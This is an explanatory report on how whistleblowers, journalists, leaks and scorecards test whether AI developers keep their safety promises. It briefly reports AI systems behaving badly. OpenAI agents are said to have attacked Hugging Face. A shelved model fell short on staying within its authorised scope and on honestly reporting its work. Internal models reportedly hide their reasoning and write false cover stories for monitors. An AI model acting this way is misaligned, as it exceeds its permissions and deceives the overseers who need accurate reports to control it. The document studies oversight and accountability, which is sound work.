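OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

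The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason only orally, citing how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

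Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

Much of this could be true at once. Korbak could have had permission to speak to Greenblatt and still have broken a rule by doing it on Signal. The main disagreement is over what the researchers passed on, and the messages that might have settled it were automatically deleted. OpenAI has since alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Korbak believes he lost his job because of his warnings about unreadable models. Balesni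 has said part of him hopes it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because employees who don't know which message got Korbak fired can't tell what is safe to send. Their fear could also make outside evaluators less effective, since evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

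OpenAI has fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

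In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An employer can nearly always name another reason, and it holds the personnel files. Most of the named employees in the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied said they had lost their jobs or had to accept worse ones.

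### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Breaking a voluntary promise is often legal, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Sayidali and colleagues write that U.S. federal law protects private-sector workers who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that nearly every state outside New York protects only reports of legal violations. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government.

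SB 53 closes part of this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees, or silencing them by contract, when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. The second ground matters more for broken promises, because a large developer violates SB 53 when it ignores its own framework. An employee who reported Larkfield's nine-day test could rely on that ground without showing that the test put lives at risk.

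The protection still has gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who sees only the computing budget would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't cover reports about promises that were never in the framework, or that the company removed before the release. These rules wouldn't protect the contractor in the Larkfield example, because he isn't an employee and he went to a reporter.

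The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of law. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a report about a skipped test might qualify, though one about a missed target for research spending probably wouldn't.

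The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security lapses, violations of federal law or a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is legal. A broken promise wouldn't be enough by itself, but the bill would protect an employee who reported that a company had skipped promised tests and reasonably believed this put the public in danger.

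Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, sponsors will have to start again under the Democratic majorities described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's office says the draft federal package would also federalise California's frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

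There are few figures on how often AI staff use these channels. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, but that is a count of departures, not reports. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised totals of employee reports every year from 2027. A low total could mean that developers are keeping their promises, or that employees who know of broken promises have chosen not to report them to the Attorney General.

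## Investigative reporting from sources, leaked files and court records

An insider who won't go to an authority, or who went to one and heard nothing back, can still talk to a reporter. The reporter then has to turn one person's account into a claim a publisher will stand behind. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised became public largely this way.

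### From a tip to a published claim

Suppose the Larkfield contractor calls a reporter and says the company tested its model for nine days instead of thirty. She first asks how he knows. He ran the tests, so he knows the dates firsthand, but she needs someone else to tell her whether a manager approved an exception.

She then looks for a second person who learned of the nine days independently. A colleague who heard about it from the contractor adds almost nothing, because if the contractor is wrong, so is the colleague. An accountant who paid the testing firm for nine days' work would be much more useful. So would a document she has confirmed is genuine, for example by showing a passage to someone who should have received it. She also has to find the testing rule as it stood on the day of the release, because without it she can't show that the short test broke a promise.

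Before publishing, she sends Larkfield the specific claims and a deadline for replying. The reply can keep her from making a mistake, since Larkfield might have records of another 21 days of testing at a different firm. But the company also learns from her questions that someone has talked, so she may wait until late in her reporting to send them.

An editor, and for a risky story a lawyer, then asks what supports each sentence. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it, so a record of careful checking is also a legal defence. The review often changes the wording, so "Larkfield broke its testing rule" may become "Larkfield tested the model for nine days, according to two people familiar with the matter".

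When a news story cites people "familiar with the matter," it means the reporter believes they know what they are talking about. Readers can't tell whether these people were in the room, read the minutes or heard about it from someone else, or whether two of them learned it independently.

The number of sources can also vary between claims in the same story. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Two people said OpenAI was now changing its approach. Only one said that a senior executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August, so a reader who remembers the story as having five sources will overrate that claim.

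The five sources in the Reuters story said that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain its model weights and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would protect unreleased weights. If OpenAI's reply is accurate, the sources described poor security but not a breach of that promise.

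"Viewed by" is stronger, because the reporter has read the words herself. It is weaker than "obtained by", which usually means that the newsroom has a copy and can ask others to examine it. A source who shows a reporter messages on a phone chooses which ones she sees. "Viewed by" also applies only to the contents of the messages, so any account of what the company did next needs its own source.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

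On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it a large amount of computing power, or compute. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. In the summary, OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence and expects "many teams to contribute".

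The words "to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. Press coverage immediately obscured this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total. The longer version also commits the compute to a problem, which several teams might work on, while the shorter one can be read as committing it to the new team. Neither version includes a schedule for providing the compute.

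The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). Leike publicly complained about compute, though the posts reporters quoted didn't mention the 20%. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

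Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) linked them to the pledge in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. By their account, OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far too small. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

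This is fairly strong evidence. The account is specific enough that the company could have contradicted it, and it fits what Leike had said under his own name. Five of the sources said the shortage had got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said it had been there from the start. That disagreement makes it less likely that they had agreed on a story beforehand.

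But six sources close to such a small team had probably discussed the shortage with one another, so their accounts may not all be independent. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or, under OpenAI's exit agreements, their equity.

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20% of compute it had pledged. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

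Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. The team should then have had 2,000 chips in the first year on the first reading, 500 on the second and 100 to 200 on the third. The six sources' statement rules out anything near 2,000 but not 500, because Kahn gave no figure for what the team received.

A figure emerged almost two years later, in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Farrow and Marantz had worked for about 18 months, interviewed more than a hundred people and collected internal documents, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, descris de foști colaboratori drept „un mincinos cronic”*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*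 (2026) summarised the investigation the day it appeared.

The new figure is too low for the 5% reading, probably even if it refers to OpenAI's total compute at the time rather than the July 2023 pool. If the company had doubled its chips to 20,000, for instance, 2% would be 400, fewer than the 500 the 5% reading requires. The age of the hardware widens the shortfall, because an old chip does less work than a new one.

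The figure does match the third reading, in which the team would have started with 1% or 2% and received most of the compute in the fourth year. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, before most of the compute was due. On any of these readings, the team itself didn't get what OpenAI had announced.

OpenAI could still make a narrower defence. The four years don't end until July 2027, and the longer version of the pledge lets other teams contribute. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm. If their later work counts, the company might claim to be catching up. Checking that would require internal records of how much compute each project used and an agreed definition of alignment research. The defence seems weak, given how often managers refused the original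 team's requests, but the pledge's wording allows it.

Kahn attributes his information to people who knew the team, so employees were the detectors here under the rule that Dyck, Morse and Zingales applied to fraud. But Kahn contributed a good deal himself. Leike had described a shortage, and it took a reporter to find out whether the company had missed the number it had promised.

### Ignored warnings and a shelved model

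*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *New York Times*, 29 September 2026) draws on written evidence as well as sources. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told top executives in emails, which the *Times* viewed, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time.

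The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures rests on the employees' word. They spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the matter. A note in the story says that information from an anonymous source must be newsworthy and credible, but doesn't say how the reporters checked the employees' account.

The story doesn't compare the emails with a particular promise, but California's lawsuit over the attack cites one, OpenAI's alleged assurance of constant oversight. The emails could help the state argue that executives knew of a problem. They wouldn't prove that the oversight was missing, because employees can find monitoring inadequate even when the company is doing all it said it would. To settle that, the state would need the exact wording of the assurance and the monitoring logs.

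OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for them and recognises "a need to move faster", according to the full story in DT Next, an Indian newspaper. In the reported reply, he doesn't dispute the emails or explain why executives went ahead. DT Next also reproduces the *Times*'s disclosure that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The lawsuit is a reason to look harder at how the *Times* framed the story, but has little bearing on whether the emails are genuine.

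Pusateri also said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that outside security researchers reported, but named sources in the *Times* disputed this. Researchers at the security company Hacktron said OpenAI at first objected to their methods. In Slack messages that the *Times* saw, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, said his team's report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

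The 2023 White House commitments included rewarding outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI formally kept that promise by paying both groups, though Wardle considered $500 low for such a severe flaw. Their accounts are easier to check than the employees' claims because both groups gave their names and OpenAI acknowledged their work.

The day before, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. This time a named executive confirmed the central claim. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

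OpenAI committed in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and it has claimed to hold new models to an "extremely high bar". On the facts reported, OpenAI acted as such promises require, so the *Journal* hadn't exposed a breach. Jain told the *Journal* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out. Without the tests' names, the scores or the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have stopped a slightly better model, or whether an earlier one should have failed.

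The story changed as other outlets repeated it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* opens by saying that OpenAI has "scrapped" the public release, but later says the company will keep refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6. The *Times* wrote that OpenAI was holding the model back over "security concerns", whereas Jain had talked about scope and honest reporting. Jain's statement is the best starting point for checking later whether OpenAI kept its word, because releasing an improved version would not break a decision to hold back this one.

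### Two dozen sources and no breach

Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on 24 November 2026. The article cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, about four times as many sources as Kahn had for the compute story. The sources said that unreleased models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

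With this many sources, the fears are probably common, at least among employees who will talk to a reporter. That doesn't show that the fears are correct or that either company has broken a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Seoul commitments, which might apply, as might Dario Amodei's promise, then five days old, to pace Anthropic's training and deployment. But a company that is still debating whether to release a model hasn't yet broken a promise by releasing it. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which is a prediction about what the companies will do.

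One claim in the story could lead to evidence of a breach. Sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a developer had promised to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, and knew that the reasoning was misleading, its safeguard might not be working as described. Mills doesn't link the claim to a particular promise. A reporter pursuing it would need to know which model it was, what the developer had promised about it and what staff had seen in the tests.

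An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. These replies are consistent with what the employees said. Neither company's reply to Mills included figures or dates that would let an outsider check the delays.

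### Leaked rules and a draft law

A genuine internal document can settle arguments that sources can't, because the company can hardly deny having written it. But people ignore rules, abandon drafts and send emails about plans they never carry out. To show that a company broke a promise, a reporter usually has to connect the document to something the company did.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualises children. Reuters's questions led Meta to remove the passages before the story came out.

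The leak showed that Meta's instructions to its staff conflicted with the policy it described in public. The conflict was hard to dismiss as one employee's slip, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. But the rules alone couldn't show how often a chatbot had spoken to a child in this way, because a model can refuse things its rules permit and do things they forbid. Chat logs or tests of the chatbots would be better evidence.

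Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill is even less directly about conduct, because it proposes what the law should be. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, criticised it at length. By his account, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

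The draft would also stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. That would remove much of SB 53, including one of the few ways to compare a developer's conduct with the rules it must publish.

Even when the text of a draft is available, its purpose can be unclear. This draft lists the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk among the powers that states would lose. But nothing connects this clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep the power as the draft stands. Wiblin thinks Anthropic meant to take it away, since he can't see why else the clause would be there. That's plausible, but the clause could also be left over from an earlier version.

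Wiblin reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic also said it would rewrite the passage on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Wiblin suggests that one reason for the high bar in court is that some Trump administration officials are hostile to Anthropic and might use a broad power to halt training against it.

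Anthropic presents itself as favoring regulation to reduce AI's risks. The draft is hard to reconcile with that image, and Wiblin objects that the company circulated it privately, where insiders and outsiders could hardly challenge it. However, general support for regulation doesn't commit a company to any particular bill, so the leak exposed a gap between Anthropic's reputation and its lobbying rather than a broken promise. The public still has good reason to know about that gap.

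### Court files and private notes

Lawsuits can expose documents that no insider would dare to leak. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. His case put internal emails from OpenAI's early years on the public record. In one from 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

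Some parts of a court file deserve more trust than others. The complaint contains what one side alleges, in the most damaging wording its lawyers can defend. An email attached as an exhibit is a record from the time, but one side chose it from thousands. Witnesses who lie under oath can be prosecuted, but memories fade and witnesses have interests. In May 2026 a jury ruled against Musk, Fortune reported. The verdict doesn't make his emails less genuine, but his lawyers' account of what the emails meant shouldn't be treated as proven.

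A compilation can easily obscure the differences between kinds of sources. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a long report on the company's governance, leaders and safety culture. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, reports that it draws on legal complaints, media reports, open letters and social media posts. News outlets had already published much of the material, so the two groups mostly amplified it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

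Collecting scattered reports makes patterns easier to see, but readers can count the same evidence twice. For example, Nolan's summary of former colleagues' doubts about Altman cites an *Atlantic* article and a book, *Empire of AI*, both by the journalist Karen Hao. She may well have had separate sources for each, but they are not two independent investigations. Similarly, an allegation from Musk's complaint could appear in a newspaper and then in a compilation, and seem better supported each time.

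Private notes also reflect the writer's point of view. For *The New Yorker*, Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei kept while working at OpenAI. The notes concern one of OpenAI's oldest safety commitments, a charter clause that committed the company to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if that rival came closer to building advanced AI safely. Tech Brew reports that this "merge and assist" clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

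If Amodei's notes are right, OpenAI had publicly promised something that Microsoft could stop it from doing, and the public didn't learn of the veto from OpenAI. But Amodei left after disagreements with OpenAI's leaders and now runs a competitor, so his notes aren't neutral. The contract with Microsoft would be better evidence of the veto, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI had broken the promise, since no merger of this kind is known to have come up for Microsoft to block.

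Sometimes there is no document to leak. Tech Brew also reports that the independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's 2023 removal never produced a written report, so a reporter who wants to know what the investigators concluded has to ask the people who took part and compare their recollections.

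## Trackers and scorecards that follow published policies

Anyone can read a developer's published policies, so outsiders can check them without a leak or an inside source. Watchdog groups and academics do this with change trackers and scorecards. A change tracker saves dated copies of policy pages and reports what the company edits. A scorecard grades several companies on the same list of indicators, mostly using what they have published by a certain date.

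### How a change tracker works

The simplest tracker is a list. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies that had published a safety framework, with the dates each framework was published and last updated. It also listed the Seoul signatories that had published nothing. Readers can see from a new date that a company has changed its policy, but not what it changed.

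To find out how a policy has changed, someone must have saved the earlier version. The tracker compares the newest copy with the previous one, usually with software that marks every altered word. The software marks a corrected typo the same way as a change from "thirty days" to "an appropriate period", so a person has to decide which edits matter.

The time between copies limits what a tracker can prove. Suppose a tracker has a copy of Larkfield's framework from 1 February, with the thirty-day rule, and one from 1 April, without it. The tracker can't tell from these copies whether Larkfield removed the rule before its 1 March release, which would be a weakened commitment, or afterwards, which would make the release a breach. Even daily copies might not settle it, because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change.

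The Midas Project keeps a public log called Watchtower. Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it covers both changes to safety policies and violations of them. Anyone with both versions of a policy can check an entry about a change. An entry about a violation is harder to check and easier to dispute, because it depends on how the Midas Project interprets the rule. The group sometimes questions the company first, as it did with Google over an update to one of its Gemini models.

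### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require the company to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

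People at Anthropic explained the change in public, so nobody needed to compare versions to discover it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rule had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

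Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously, since outsiders can see a company drop a pledge in public but will probably never find out if it avoids a pause by persuading itself that a model isn't dangerous. However, any safety rule that costs money creates some pressure to misjudge whether it applies, so the same argument could justify dropping most such rules.

Anthropic gave its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* requires, so the change weakened a commitment without breaching it. But it is debatable whether a company can drop its own rule on pausing and still claim to honour the Seoul pledge to stop when it can't keep risks below its thresholds.

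WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" is wrong for Anthropic's pause pledge, because the company acknowledged that change. When a company doesn't mention an edit, only someone with the old copy can notice it, and small changes just before a release are the most likely to slip through. The Midas Project's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark* (2025) alleged that last-minute changes had already weakened the policy by July 2025. Someone who read only the changed version would see nothing wrong with the release that followed.

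Gallagher also describes a move that a tracker comparing versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the new law. She calls it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If only the thinner document counts under SB 53, the law didn't require Anthropic to justify dropping the pause, and breaking the more detailed policy wouldn't violate the law's requirement to comply with a framework. Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic on this point.

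### Grading the Seoul promises

The sixteen original Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. On 19 February The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded their compliance. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

The ten included Meta and xAI, though both appeared on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. METR recorded whether a company had published a framework, while the Midas Project also judged its contents. xAI's framework was a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late.

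Scorecards work well on a promise like this one, which had a deadline and required something the public could see. The Midas Project took nine days to report which companies had missed the deadline, and it needed no inside help. Readers can check for themselves that a framework is missing, but they can't check a B- in the same way because it reflects the group's opinion of the framework's quality. The group also found risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

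Ten months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks and concluded that vague commitments still make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to leave less room for opinion by splitting the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They assessed the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 76%,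 and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so scoring even yes-or-no indicators took a lot of judgment.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. They considered this fair because it let each company control its own score. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A score of zero therefore means that the team found too little public evidence, and doesn't show that the company broke its promise.

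The difference between what a company does and what it discloses matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that it keeps secret gets the same zero as a company with none. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The individual scores they report average 17%.

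Companies could also earn points without doing anything. Fourteen got full marks for helping users recognise AI-made audio and images, but eight of them made no models that produce either.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used company documents, test results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

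No company got more than a C+. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI has a C in the report's table because it fell 0.02 short of a C+, but the grade is a C+ in the report's text.

The experts were most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Another wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

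The overall grades hardly reflect this. Anthropic had scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, so its score rose slightly over the year in which it dropped its pause pledge, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the institute changed some indicators in between. A reader who followed only the headline grade would have missed the change that worried the experts most. The index was also slow to cover that change, coming out more than four months after the new policy.

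Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades for "existential safety", which depend heavily on how dangerous the grader thinks AI is. It matters less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies.

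Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls, and the company argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models. Releasing weights may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, and Mistral had none. Chinese companies have a better case against the index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in 2025 that it graded them on norms of self-governance that are much less prominent in China, where regulations already covered advanced AI.

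Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He cited the rise in participation since the early editions as a sign that they care. But participation seems to have stopped growing. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five also answered in December 2025, when the institute graded eight.

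The institute says it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The experts would depend on an insider or a reporter to learn that a report was false, as the institute did with OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full policy, and it did so only after the press exposed its non-disparagement clauses.

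### Why scorecards disagree

Meta scored 67% for its White House commitments, tying with Amazon for fifth place among sixteen companies, but got a D+ in the 2026 index. The scorecards covered different promises and practices, and used evidence from about a year and a half apart. Their treatment of child safety shows that they also had different grading rules.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation. They knew that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse, but their rule was to credit a constructive step even if the company also did things that contradicted it. The index's experts also looked at harm. One called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a jury finding of $375 million. Meta got a D- for current harms.

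Both judgments can be correct, since a company can fund child protection and still run products that harm children. Neither shows that a company broke the White House pledge on "protecting children", because that pledge is as vague as the one to prioritise research.

Scorecards can also rank the same two companies in opposite order. Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 as an unfunded project that he described as "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). He listed actions that companies could take for safety and graded each company on them. In a July 2025 copy of his scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous AI and Anthropic 14%. A year later, the experts at the Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic slightly higher in their nearest equivalent category, existential safety, giving it a D+ and Google DeepMind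 a D.

Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. The Future of Life Institute used his list of companies' safety research in its own index, along with indicators and evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, another nonprofit that rates AI companies. Scorecards may therefore agree because they use the same data. According to the institute, as of July 2026 Stein-Perlman had not updated AI Lab Watch since September 2025.

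A company can sometimes avoid criticism for breaking its promises by publishing fewer of them. The index's experts criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta because their treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their policies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no published policy to be judged against, and some experts noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. But the index also gives credit for having a policy, so the lack of one didn't help these three much, and they all got an F for governance.

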